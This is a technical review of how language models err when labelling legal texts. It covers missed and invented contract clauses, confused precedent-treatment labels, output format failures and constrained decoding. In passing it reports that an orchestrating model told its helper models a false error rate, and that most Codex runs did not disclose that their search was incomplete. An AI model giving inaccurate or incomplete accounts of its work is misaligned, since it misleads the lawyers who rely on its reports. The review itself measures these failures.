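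| Share of each model's errors | BERT-MRC | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right words, wrong label | 29.0% | 38.2% |
| Reported words that have no gold label | 11.1% | 25.2% |
| Missed a name altogether | 45.5% | 13.7% |
| Wrong start or end | 14.4% | 22.9% |

Llama's most common error was choosing the wrong label, followed by false finds. Neither model invented a label. Zhan and colleagues attribute the wrong labels to a conflict between what the model learned in its original training and the dataset's rules. Some false finds may be mistakes in the gold labels. For example, Llama labelled "Super 12", a rugby competition, as miscellaneous, which is arguably right.

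The task can also encourage a model to find a relevant clause where there is none. For example, the CUAD question "What is the renewal term after the initial term expires?" presupposes that the contract renews. In about 70% of contract-question pairs, the contract has no relevant clause, and the model has to report that.

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) report in *MExAS* that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models, had to find clinical notes containing a medical error and divided the work among several smaller models. It wrote in their prompt that about 50% of the notes contained errors, but the real share was 3.8%. The smaller models found 96.7% of the errors, but only about half of the notes they flagged contained one. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the task with an accurate prompt, so it is unclear how much the wrong rate contributed to the false flags.

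A designer can also deliberately make a system report clauses more readily. Tekin set RoBERTa's thresholds for reporting a clause low enough to find 90% of the clauses in a separate set of contracts. On the test contracts, RoBERTa found 82.2% of the clauses, but it also reported at least one clause for 45.4% of the questions that had no answer. The contracts used to set the thresholds had no examples of source code escrow, so RoBERTa never reported that clause and missed all five passages that contained it.

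### How often models miss contract clauses or report absent ones

Liu and colleagues tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on CUAD's test contracts. Each model received a whole contract and a question, and had to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause". The rate of wrong "no related clause" answers was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.1% for GPT-4.1 and 30.6% for a compressed version of the small open model Qwen3 8B. The definition of this rate leaves the denominator unclear. It is most likely the number of questions that have an answer. It can't be the number of all questions, because only about 30% of them have an answer to miss.

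A low rate can simply mean that a model nearly always quotes something. Gemma 3 4B never wrongly answered "no related clause", which Liu and colleagues call impressive, but its F1 was only 0.188. The published scores allow an estimate of false finds for the better models. Besides F1, the study reports F2, which gives recall more weight:

$$F2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

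Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 of 0.497 and F2 of 0.604 imply a precision of about 0.38 and a recall of about 0.71. If the scores pool all the questions, Gemini reported a clause for nearly half of the questions that had no answer, and GPT-4.1 did so for about a fifth. Recall is well below what you would expect from the omission rates because a quotation that left out any part of the labelled clause counted as a miss.

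*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) measured both kinds of error directly on all 510 contracts, running each of four models three times. The paper's accuracy figures imply that an average contract contains about 13 of the 41 clause types. The last two columns of the table use that estimate to convert the error rates into errors per contract.

| Model | Present clauses missed | Absent clauses reported | Omissions per contract | False finds per contract |
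|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gemini-3-flash | 4.5% | 19.1% | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| gpt-5.2 | 11.6% | 11.8% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| qwen3-32b | 10.8% | 13.4% | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| llama-3.3-70b | 18.0% | 7.7% | 2.4 | 2.1 |

In this comparison, models that wrongly reported fewer clauses tended to miss more of the clauses that were present, and accuracy alone does not show this. Llama 3.3 had the highest accuracy of the four models, 89.0%, because it reported clauses least often and most clause types are absent from most contracts. But it missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses, a group that includes liability caps. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the error rates for gpt-5.2 and gemini-3-flash are probably higher than those of the companies' current best models.

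A model can also find the right clause but report its content wrongly. Yadav and Gurugubelli had another model, gemini-2.5-flash, compare each extracted clause with the gold text, and it rejected 51% to 57% of them. The comparison was strict and no human expert checked it, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The differences between models are more informative. gpt-5.2 added a condition in 21.0% of its wrong versions, while qwen3-32b more often left one out, in 23.7% of its wrong versions. Models got the content of numeric clauses wrong especially often, even though the prompt listed what did not count as each type. Yadav and Gurugubelli suspect that figures familiar from training, such as a typical $5 million cap, override the instructions, but this is a guess because they did not test the prompt without the list.

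### Items in documents that the model never processed

These contract tests all gave the model the whole contract. In a large collection, software often has to select what the model sees, so a relevant item may never reach the model. Zhang and colleagues built search tasks from ten text collections, each containing about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, roughly 5% of them relevant. They tested three agents, which are models that can run searches and write programs. On samples of 100 documents, half of them relevant, the agents' average F1 scores were between 92.9% and 94.0%. When the agents had to search half of each full collection, the best one, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 64.4%.

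Some of that fall follows mathematically from the relevant items being rare, but recall fell too. Running in OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-6.1-Sol found 62.8% of the relevant documents and GPT-6-Astra found 69.6%. They typically inspected a small sample, wrote search rules and applied them to the rest. On three tasks, two of them legal, 84% to 98% of the documents they missed had never appeared in the model's input. When at least half of a relevant document had appeared there, they returned it 91% of the time.

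The search rules can bring back crude word matching. To search for false claims, GPT-6-Astra wrote a program that compared the words of each claim with the evidence. The program missed a claim that swapped two reviewers' ratings because both numbers were in the evidence.

Opus 5.5 had the smaller models do most of the reading and found 81.9% of the relevant documents, at nearly nine times the cost of GPT-6.1-Sol. All three agents had very high recall on CUAD, where the documents were single clauses and the whole collection could roughly fit into one model's input. The low recall elsewhere is therefore probably due more to search than to difficulty recognising a clause.

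### Which mistake costs more in due diligence

In due diligence, a buyer's lawyers read the target company's contracts before a deal closes. Liu and colleagues note that the buyer can lower its price or walk away if the review finds a serious problem. If a model misses a clause that lets a major customer terminate after a change of control, the buyer may lose that chance and pay for revenue that disappears once the deal closes.

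A false find usually does less harm than an omission, provided that somebody checks it. The model supplies a quotation, which a lawyer can compare with the contract in a few minutes. Discovering an omission means rereading the contract, because there is no quotation to check. For this work, gemini-3-flash is therefore preferable to Llama 3.3, even though Llama is more accurate. Gemini-3-flash makes 0.6 omissions and 5.3 false finds per contract, while Llama makes 2.4 omissions and 2.1 false finds. Checking still takes time, though. In a deal with 200 contracts, gemini-3-flash would produce more than 1,000 false finds, and tired reviewers may start to accept them without checking.

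False finds are dangerous when they reassure the client. Yadav and Gurugubelli give the example of an invented liability cap that reviewers miss. The client then believes its losses are limited and may rely on that for months. A reported cap therefore needs checking as carefully as a missing one.

A lawyer can also compensate for an omission more easily if the system discloses that its search was incomplete. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Opus 5.5 did this in 72 of its 100 runs. The final message gave no such warning in 184 of the 200 Codex runs.

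## Why do models confuse closely related legal categories?

Models confuse closely related legal labels partly because the labels overlap. A court can criticise an earlier decision and refuse to follow it in the same sentence, so a lawyer could defend either label. The most direct evidence comes from Demir and Canbaz, who asked four language models from 2025 how later US courts had treated 239 cited precedents. The best models did well when a court had distinguished a precedent on its facts, but badly when they had to choose among several labels for disapproval.

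### Seventeen labels in five groups

The gold labels come from Paul Hellyer's comparison of three commercial citators. Hellyer took 357 pairs of a precedent and a later case citing it, in which at least one citator had marked the treatment as negative. According to Niedringhaus, all three citators agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 pairs. Hellyer read the opinions, noted which of the citators' phrases were acceptable and corrected others. Demir and Canbaz dropped the pairs that Hellyer considered open to reasonable disagreement, which left 329, and found the full text of the later opinion for 239 of these.

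They then sorted the detailed labels into five broad groups. The numbers in brackets show how many pairs accept each label.

| Broad group | Detailed labels | Pairs accepting the group |
|---|---|---:|
| Invalidated | Overruling recognized by (18), Overruled (6), Abrogation recognized by (4), Reversed by (2), Implied overruling recognized by (1) | 30 |
| Criticized or questioned | Criticized by (36), Disagreed with by (10), Questioned by (9), Called into doubt by (8), Disapproved as stated in (1) | 49 |
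| Limited or distinguished | Distinguished by (132), Not followed by (21), Declined to extend by (9), Limitation of holding recognized by (1) | 156 |
| Conflict noted | Disagreement recognized by (10), Among conflicting authorities noted in (8) | 16 |
| Neutral citation | Neutral (10) | 10 |

The totals exceed 239 because 46 pairs have more than one acceptable detailed label. Each model gave one label per pair, which counted as correct if it matched any acceptable label. A citator had wrongly marked the ten neutral pairs as negative.

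Near misses are likely with this label set because it combines the vocabularies of competing companies. Kirschenfeld found precedents that KeyCite described as "called into doubt by" a later case and Shepard's described as "questioned by" the same case. This label set treats the two phrases as separate labels. "Abrogation recognized by" and "Implied overruling recognized by" are also hard to tell apart, since LexisNexis defines abrogating a case as effectively but not explicitly overruling it.

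The labels also describe different aspects of a decision. "Not followed by" describes what the later court did with the precedent, while "Criticized by" describes what it thought of the reasoning. "Overruling recognized by" means the later court reports that another court overruled the precedent. A single paragraph can include all three, so a model can read it correctly and still pick the wrong label.

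### Accuracy on the groups and on the detailed labels

| Model | Prompt | Five groups | Detailed labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Zero-shot | 79.1% | 64.6% |
| | Few-shot | 77.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Zero-shot | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| | Few-shot | 73.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Zero-shot | 76.0% | 67.7% |
| | Few-shot | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | Zero-shot | 69.5% | 53.6% |
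| | Few-shot | 53.5% | 54.8% |

These scores look weaker when compared with those of a program that ignores the text and always gives the same answer. Always answering "Distinguished by" would be right about 55% of the time on the detailed labels, slightly more often than Qwen3, and always answering "Limited or distinguished" would be right about 65% of the time on the grouped labels.

GPT-5-mini's lead on the detailed labels is too small to matter. Its published scores are consistent with 151 correct answers out of 223. The total is 223 because its results leave out the ten neutral pairs and apparently six others. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score is consistent with 152 correct answers out of 229.

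The few-shot prompt added three examples, which Demir and Canbaz picked at random from the dataset. It lowered accuracy in five of the eight comparisons. Three examples cannot cover 17 labels, and a random draw from this dataset will more often than not include at least two examples labeled "Distinguished by".

The next table breaks down GPT-5-mini's zero-shot answers for the more common labels. The counts follow from the published precision and recall.

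| Label | Pairs accepting it | Times the model used it | Times it was right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Distinguished by | 126 | 109 | 104 |
| Criticized by | 36 | 11 | 4 |
| Not followed by | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Overruling recognized by | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Disagreed with by | 10 | 17 | 8 |
| Among conflicting authorities noted in | 8 | 24 | 7 |
| Declined to extend by | 8 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5-mini correctly identified "Criticized by" in only 11% of the pairs for which that label is accepted. It was never right about five other labels: "Questioned by" (nine pairs), "Abrogation recognized by" (four), "Reversed by" (two), and two labels with one pair each.

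Demir and Canbaz attribute the pattern mainly to how common each label is, but that does not explain the result for "Criticized by". It is the second most common label, yet GPT-5-mini did far better on "Disagreed with by", which is rarer and means almost the same thing. More likely, GPT-5-mini often confused the two labels, but this is a guess because the published scores do not show which labels it mixed up.

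The 11% recall also exaggerates the problem. If both "Criticized by" and "Disagreed with by" are correct for a pair, a model that answers "Disagreed with by" is right overall, but its answer still counts as a miss in the recall for "Criticized by".

On the five groups, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified 21 of the 30 invalidated precedents and 27 of the 49 criticized or questioned ones. Demir and Canbaz suggest that the model was less likely to answer "Neutral" because most of the labels on the list were negative. The results are evidence against this, because the model answered "Neutral" about 15 times when only ten pairs were neutral. Five of those answers were correct.

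None of this shows how much of an opinion a model needs to see. Demir and Canbaz write in one place that the models received only the paragraphs discussing the precedent, and in another that they received the full text, which averaged about 7,300 tokens. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) examines a separate task, finding which case a long opinion overruled.

### Newer models on related precedents

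Newer models would probably score higher. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) provides some evidence on models from early 2026, although it tests a different task. The model reads a paragraph and the text of a case the paragraph cites, then answers yes or no on whether the case supports the claim. In one small experiment, Verma replaced the right case with one that the right case had distinguished or criticised, so the substitute addressed a related legal point but did not support the claim.

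Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 91% of the distinguished substitutes and 81% of the criticised ones, and it rejected none of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 74% and 68%, respectively. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rejected about three quarters of the valid citations. Each test set had at most 37 citations, so one answer changes a score by about three points or more.

Verma's main experiment suggests why models have difficulty with related material. When Verma swapped in an unrelated case, the 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, so the citation pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught between 37% and 61% of the errors in court opinions. In about two thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation included the claim that the page directly supported the point.

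Verma concludes that the models treat a shared topic as support. The same error would lead models to confuse similar labels, because a passage that criticises a precedent and one that distinguishes it can share most of their vocabulary. But this evidence is indirect, since Verma did not test the models on choosing treatment labels.

### *In re Matthews* and *Kail v. Heckler*

Demir and Canbaz had the models give their reasoning and quote a supporting excerpt, and analysed two of the mistakes in detail. The first concerns *In re Matthews*, a 1984 decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. In 1990, a bankruptcy court in Illinois that was not bound by *Matthews* refused to follow its rule, writing that it led to "unintended and inequitable results". The model answered "Criticized or questioned", but the gold label was "Not followed by", which belongs to the group "Limited or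 distinguished".

Both answers are defensible, because the model's label describes the court's reason and the gold label describes its action, but the score still counts the model's answer as an error. To choose correctly, the model needed a priority rule, such as "label what the court did with the precedent, even if the court also criticised it", rather than more legal knowledge.

The second mistake is a real misreading. In a later case, a claimant read *Kail v. Heckler*, another Ninth Circuit decision from 1984, too broadly, and the court rejected that reading. The model answered "Limited or distinguished" because the court seemed to be narrowing *Kail*. The gold label was "Neutral" because the court left the precedent as it was, and the prompt had told the model to consider only the treatment of the precedent itself.

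Clearer definitions of "Limited" and "Neutral" would probably not fix this mistake, because the model has to identify what the court is rejecting before it can apply either definition.

### Weighing mistakes by severity

Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, and it would count an overruled case labelled "Neutral" in the same way. Demir and Canbaz therefore propose *Average Severity Error*. They rank the five groups from 1 to 5: neutral citation (1), conflict noted (2), limited or distinguished (3), criticized or questioned (4) and invalidated (5). The error for each answer is the distance between the rank of the model's label, $p_i$, and the rank of the gold label, $g_i$. The metric is the average over all $n$ answers:

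$$\text{Average Severity Error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-g_i|$$

Suppose two models each label ten precedents and get eight right. Model A labels two criticized cases "Limited or distinguished". Each mistake is one rank off, so its score is (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2. Model B labels two overruled cases "Neutral". Each mistake is four ranks off, so its score is (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8. Both models have 80% accuracy, but a lawyer using Model B might cite two cases that are no longer good law.

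The metric also changes the ranking of the real models. In the zero-shot test on the five groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly more accurate than Qwen3 but had a worse severity error, 0.582 against 0.536. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest severity error, 0.393. Its 50 wrong answers were off by nearly two ranks on average (about 94 in total), so many of its mistakes were not between neighbouring groups.

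One weakness of the metric is that it treats all steps between ranks as equal. Labelling an overruled case "Criticized" and labelling a neutral citation "Conflict noted" both count as an error of 1. The first mistake is far more serious, because a lawyer can still rely on a criticised case but usually not on an overruled one.

The measure also ignores the direction of the mistake. Labelling an overruled case "Neutral" and labelling a neutral case "Overruled" both count as errors of 4, but the second is a false alarm, which usually does less harm than the false reassurance given by the first, as in contract review. An easy improvement would be to report two averages, one for answers that understate the damage to a precedent and one for answers that overstate it.

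A more surprising problem is that the metric rewards a model for always choosing the middle rank. Suppose a program answers "Limited or distinguished" for all 239 pairs, and an answer costs nothing if it matches any acceptable label. It is right for 156 pairs. Of the other 83, at most 40 are two ranks away, because only 30 pairs accept "Invalidated" and ten accept "Neutral". The rest are one rank away. The program's score is therefore at most

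$$\frac{40 \times 2 + 43 \times 1}{239} \approx 0.51$$

This is better than five of the eight results on the five groups, including GPT-5-mini's zero-shot score of 0.528, but the program would never identify an overruled case. Anyone using the metric should also report recall for invalidated precedents.

The ranking is open to dispute. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal Indicators and analysis phrases* gives "Criticized by" and "Distinguished by" the same yellow signal and "Questioned by" an orange one. Demir and Canbaz instead rank "Criticized by" above "Distinguished by" and group "Criticized by" with "Questioned by".

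### Merging labels

Grouping the detailed labels removes many near misses, because confusing two labels in the same group no longer counts as an error. Zero-shot accuracy was 4 to 16 points higher with the groups than with the detailed labels, depending on the model. Much of this gain comes from the test being easier, since a program that always gives the most common answer also gains about 10 points.

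Merging similar labels can hide a distinction that matters to a lawyer. LexisNexis uses "Criticized by" when a later court disagrees with a precedent's reasoning or result, even if that court has no power to weaken the precedent. It uses "Questioned by" when later events, such as an overruling or a new statute, have put the precedent's validity in doubt. Demir and Canbaz nevertheless write that the practical difference between the two labels can be marginal.

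In Kirschenfeld's example, *Brandenburger v. Thompson* had accepted an exception to the usual rule on who pays legal fees, but the Supreme Court later rejected that exception in another case. When a federal court in Ohio listed *Brandenburger* among the affected decisions, Shepard's labelled it "questioned by" and KeyCite "disagreed with by". Kirschenfeld judged only Shepard's label accurate. The merged scheme turns both labels into "Criticized or questioned", so a lawyer cannot tell whether the Ohio court disagreed with *Brandenburger* or the Supreme Court had already rejected the exception.

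The other groups also lose information. "Invalidated" combines reversals, where a higher court undoes the judgment in the same dispute, with overrulings, where a court rejects the precedent's rule in a different case. "Limited or distinguished" combines decisions where the court found a precedent irrelevant to the facts with decisions where the court refused to follow it.

The groups also separate nearly interchangeable labels. Kirschenfeld treated KeyCite's "declined to follow by" as equivalent to Shepard's "criticized by" in *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, but the corresponding labels here belong to different groups, so the model's answer on *In re Matthews* was still wrong after merging.

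A database could avoid losing information by storing the detailed label and using software to derive the group from it. This may also be more accurate than asking the model for the group directly. When Demir and Canbaz converted Gemini 2.5 Pro's detailed zero-shot labels into groups, the severity error was 0.419, compared with 0.582 when the model assigned groups directly. However, the comparison is uneven because the detailed results appear to leave out the ten neutral pairs.

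### Accepting more than one label

Accepting several labels as correct deals with overlap without changing the label set, but only if the annotators listed the alternatives in advance. In this dataset, the alternatives are mostly phrases that a citator had already used. Where Hellyer had written a correction, Demir and Canbaz accepted only the corrected label. A defensible answer could therefore still be marked wrong, as the one on *In re Matthews* was.

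A database that stores one label per case still loses information, because it can record either the criticism of *Matthews* or the refusal to follow it, but not both.

Storing both labels would keep more information, but a better design might use separate fields for what the court did, why it did so and which court acted. The model would then not have to choose between an action and a reason, although it could make mistakes in more fields. Demir and Canbaz did not test this design.

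### Rules for the pairs that a model confuses

Researchers can give the model rules for choosing between similar labels instead of changing the labels. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, generated such rules automatically from a model's own mistakes. They first ran the model on labelled training texts and counted how often it gave one label in place of another. They kept enough of the most frequent confusions to cover at least 75% of the errors. For each mistake, a language model described what in the text pointed to the right label. It then condensed these notes into one rule for each pair of labels.

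For each new text, software picks the ten labels whose meanings seem closest to it. The right label may not be among them, so for each of the ten, the software also adds the label that the model most often confuses with it. The prompt then contains these candidates and the rules for telling them apart.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on LEDGAR, a dataset of contract clauses with 100 labels. The scores are F1, with every label weighted equally. All rows except the last use the open model Qwen3-32B.

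| What the prompt contains | F1 |
|---|---:|
| All 100 labels | 57.1 |
| All 100 labels and some examples | 57.8 |
| The ten closest labels | 54.3 |
| The ten closest labels and rules | 55.9 |
| The ten closest labels and those often confused with them | 58.3 |
| The same, with rules | 58.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the training data | 78.1 |

The full method beat the simple prompt by only 1.8 points, and most of its gain over using just the ten closest labels came from adding the commonly confused ones. The rules added another 0.6 points and, when the right label was among the candidates, reduced wrong choices from 24.9% to 22.5%. But the longer list of candidates and the rules increased the average prompt from about 1,200 tokens to 9,200.

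Fine-tuning worked much better on LEDGAR, which has 60,000 training clauses, but few legal projects have that much labelled text. When Gupta and colleagues used only about three training examples per category on a catalogue of shop products with 351 categories, their method scored 70.2, compared with 31.8 for RoBERTa. That is closer to the situation with precedents, where ten of the 17 labels have fewer than ten gold cases. But the method can only write a rule for a confusion that appears in the labelled data, and one case is too few to learn much about "Limitation of holding recognized by".

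Models still confuse some categories even with good rules. Of the 737 errors left on the shop catalogue, 21% involved categories that described the same thing under different headings, and 31% involved categories that overlapped, such as Western, ethnic and "fusion" clothing. "Called into doubt by" and "Questioned by" resemble the first kind, and *In re Matthews* resembles the second. A rule can make the answers consistent for overlapping labels, but each label then leaves out a fact. If a refusal to follow takes priority, the label for *Matthews* no longer shows the criticism.

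Rules drawn from examples can also fail to account for differences between courts. LexisNexis notes that Florida's supreme court "approves" a lower court's decision where other courts would affirm it. If a rule treats "approved" as mere agreement, a model that follows it would mislabel a decision that was upheld on appeal.

A lawyer should therefore check the rules before a model uses them. When the three researchers reviewed 50 rules for the shop catalogue, they accepted 87.3% on average and rejected about one in eight. They did not review the rules for contract clauses in the same way, though a non-lawyer would find a misleading rule harder to notice there.

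## Why do models invent labels or break the output format, and does enforcing a format help?

Language models can invent labels or break a required format because instructions in the prompt make the requested output more probable but do not rule out other output. Constrained decoding, which restricts the words a model can generate at each step, prevents most of these failures. It does not help the model choose between the allowed labels, and it can hide cases where none of them fits. Most measured failure rates come from outside law. In a 2026 study of scientific articles, failure rates ranged from 0% to 65% depending on the model.

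### Answers that are not on the list

In *Tarrow v. Bell*, an invented case, a court declines to extend a rule about house sales to leases. The model has to label this as Followed, Declined to extend, Distinguished, Criticized or Overruled. These are some of the ways it could give an answer that isn't on this list.

| The model's answer | What it is | Can software repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised | A different spelling | Yes, because only one listed label is close |
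| Refused to extend | A synonym | Yes, if a lawyer has approved the match |
| Critically distinguished | A blend of two labels | No, because either label could be the main one |
| Distinguished, Criticized | Two listed labels | Only if the instructions say which takes priority |
| Limited | A category that does not exist in this label set | No |

In law, words with similar everyday meanings can be separate technical terms, so a repair rule that replaces labels with synonyms can record the wrong event, for example by changing "Reversed" to "Overruled". The model has probably seen both KeyCite's and Shepard's phrases in training, so it may answer with one service's phrase when the list contains only the other's.

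The answer with two labels breaks only the format, since both labels are on the list. It may even be accurate if the court did two things, as in *In re Matthews*. The instructions have to specify how many values a field can take. For judgments on driving despite a ban, Knap and colleagues limited ten of the eleven fields to one value each and allowed several only in the field for further traffic violations.

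Outside law, the rate of answers that aren't on the label list varies widely. Halterman and Keith reported 45% non-compliance when small models from 2024 chose among 142 manifesto labels. Zhan and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four labels, and it invented none. A long list and a lack of training on the labels probably both make the problem worse, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate the causes. *In a Few Words* (Alexander and de Vries, 2025) cites earlier work in which models sorting search queries by purpose also invented labels.

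### Wrong keys, empty lists and other format failures

Software that stores labels often expects JSON, a text format that pairs each key (field name) with a value. For *Tarrow*, the key might be "treatment" and the value "Distinguished". The model can break this format by adding a sentence before the JSON or using a different key. It can also return an empty list, reach its length limit before writing the closing bracket, or refuse to answer.

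*Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) measured format failures before repairing any answers. Five models extracted facts such as sample sizes and statistical methods from 52 scientific articles in five fields. They either received all of a field's articles at once or processed them one at a time and then merged the results. An answer failed unless it was a non-empty list under the key the prompt requested.

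| Model | Failures, all articles at once | Failures, one article at a time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 10.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 16.9% | 65.4% |

The published counts add up to 553 failures. In 419 of them the model used the wrong key, typically "result" or "data" instead of "answers", and in 132 it returned an empty list. The other two were not JSON, so checking only for valid JSON would have caught just those two.

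Within the Qwen family, the larger model failed less often, but size does not explain the differences between model families. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma made no format errors, while a Qwen model about four times as large made many.

Tan and colleagues count empty lists as format failures, but in contract review an empty list is correct if the contract lacks the clause and an omission if the contract has it. Software cannot tell these cases apart. Requiring an explicit negative answer, such as the "no related clause" that Liu and colleagues used, helps because a blank then always means that something went wrong.

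Models also follow familiar formats better than unfamiliar ones. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 on questions with many different format rules, some deliberately odd. GPT-4.1 did best, following the format in 86.9% of cases, compared with 64.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 62.2% for GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on. One common rule asks for the final answer in curly brackets after a set command, and GPT-4.1 followed it every time. When the rule changed to square brackets, its score fell to 53%. The proposed explanation is that models memorise formats that are common in training. The questions covered science, logic and long documents, with some coding problems, so the rates do not carry over to legal labelling. But a legal project that designs its own format probably risks more format errors than one that uses plain JSON.

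The closest figure to a refusal rate for legal text comes from Bendová and colleagues, whose model failed to process five of 400 Slovak verdicts (1.25%) because of their length or a safety filter. Criminal judgments are an obvious place to expect refusals because they describe violence and sexual offences in detail.

### How repair rules create wrong labels

Developers usually write rules to extract labels from answers that don't match the format, and a bad rule can turn an invalid answer into a wrong label without anyone noticing. Suppose the model labels *Tarrow* "Not followed", which is not one of the five listed labels. If the software searches the answer for any listed label, it finds "followed" and stores "Followed", the opposite of what the model wrote.

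Default values cause a similar problem. A contract database might look for the key "liability_cap" and record "no cap" if the key is missing. If the model finds a cap but puts it under "cap_on_liability", the database records "no cap", as if the model had missed it. The Qwen models often used the wrong key, so this could produce many of these errors.

Software can also load an answer without error but misread its contents. Do, Nguyen and colleagues, in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!* (2024), asked models to extract scientific terms in YAML, a format that marks structure with indentation. Mistral was supposed to put several values under one key, such as "Task", but it created separate keys, "Task_1" and "Task_2". Noise of this general kind appeared in 65% to 88% of Mistral's YAML answers and 79% to 98% of Gemma's, depending on whether the models reasoned step by step. Both are 2024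 models, and newer ones may well do better. In the driving-ban judgments, the same error would split further violations into "violation_1" and "violation_2", and software that looked only for "violation" would record none.

Scoring software makes these mistakes too. In Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), *The Format Tax*, the first scoring program for a set of mathematics problems rejected "10%" because the gold answer was "10", and "864" because the gold answer included the unit, square inches. It also accepted a wrong final answer of 1 because the correct value, −2, appeared earlier in the response. When Lee and colleagues replaced the program with a language model to compare answers, the apparent accuracy loss from format rules fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss had come from the scoring program.

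A safer design keeps the model's original answer, records which rule changed it, and marks the field "unreadable" when no approved rule applies. Someone can then count the repairs and read a sample of them.

### Counting unreadable answers

A researcher who drops unreadable answers measures the model only on the passages where it produced something usable. The two scores are related by

$$\text{accuracy on all passages} = \text{share readable} \times \text{accuracy on readable answers}$$

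If 80 of 100 answers are readable and 72 of those are right, the model is 90% accurate on the readable answers but 72% accurate overall. Do and colleagues recommend distinguishing these two measures. The first is useful for comparing how well models apply the labels, while the second matters to someone who needs a label for every case.

Even a few missing answers can change a ranking. In the precedent study by Demir and Canbaz, GPT-5-mini narrowly led Gemini 2.5 Pro on the detailed labels, but its results apparently leave out six pairs that Gemini's include. If GPT-5-mini's answers for those pairs were unreadable and were counted as wrong, its score would be 65.9%, below Gemini's 66.4%.

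The missing answers are also unlikely to be a random sample. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) found that small models produced machine-readable output more often in JSON than in YAML or XML, and less often when clinical notes were longer. If long judgments cause the same trouble, dropping the failures would remove the most complicated cases from a legal dataset and bias any statistics drawn from it.

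Bendová and colleagues correctly counted the five unprocessed verdicts as misses. Leaving them out would have raised the match rate from 91.75% to 92.9%.

Scores calculated after repair can also mislead. Tan and colleagues fixed broken answers before calculating F1, first with fixed rules and then with a language model. With articles processed one at a time, the larger Qwen model scored best of the five at pairing each study population with its sample size, even though 41.5% of its raw answers had broken the format. A team that chose Qwen for this score but skipped the repair would get much worse results.

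### Constrained decoding, step by step

Constrained decoding prevents format errors during generation, so there is less to repair. The developer first writes the allowed outputs as a formal grammar, which can be as simple as a list of labels. The software then repeats the same steps for every token:

1. The model calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The software checks which tokens could continue the answer without breaking the grammar.
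3. It sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws the next token from them.

If $p(t)$ is the model's original probability for token $t$ and $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in A} p(s)}$$

For *Tarrow*, suppose each label is a single token and the model gives a probability of 0.50 to "Limited", which is not on the list. It gives 0.30 to "Distinguished", 0.05 to "Declined to extend", and the remaining 0.15 to other unlisted words.

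| Answer | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Limited | 0.50 | 0 |
| Distinguished | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Declined to extend | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Other unlisted words | 0.15 | 0 |

The allowed labels had a combined probability of 0.35, so blocking the others raises "Distinguished" to 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. It is still six times as probable as the right label, so blocking has added no information about which label is right.

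Blocking unlisted answers hides a sign of trouble. Before blocking, 65% of the probability was on answers outside the list, and a researcher who ran the model on many such passages would have seen "Limited" repeatedly, which would suggest a gap in the label set or an unclear definition. After blocking, the researcher sees a valid label with an apparent confidence of 86%. The researcher can still look for the problem by recording how much probability the software blocked, if the model's provider makes those figures available, or by running a sample of passages without blocking and reading the unlisted answers.

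Real labels are often several tokens long, which creates a second problem. At each step, the software blocks tokens that would break the grammar, without considering how probable the rest of the permitted label is. Suppose each word is one token and the model's probabilities for whole labels are 0.54 for "Declined to follow", which is not on the list, 0.06 for "Declined to extend" and 0.40 for "Distinguished". The first word "Declined" has a probability of 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60, and the software allows it because "Declined to extend" is on the list. After "Declined to", the software blocks "follow", leaving only "extend". The model therefore outputs "Declined to extend" 60% of the time, although it originally gave that label a probability of 6%.

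Comparing whole labels would instead give "Declined to extend" 0.06 / 0.46, or 13%, and "Distinguished" 87%. The token-by-token method favours the right label here only because two labels start with the same words. Lee and colleagues explain that exact sampling from all valid outputs is generally impractical, so researchers use approximations. But with a short list of labels, software can avoid the problem by scoring each complete label.

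Blocking does not guarantee a finished answer either. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, averaged over six open models with their separate reasoning step switched off. Some of the remaining 7.8% probably hit the length limit before they were complete.

### Why the label set needs an "other" option

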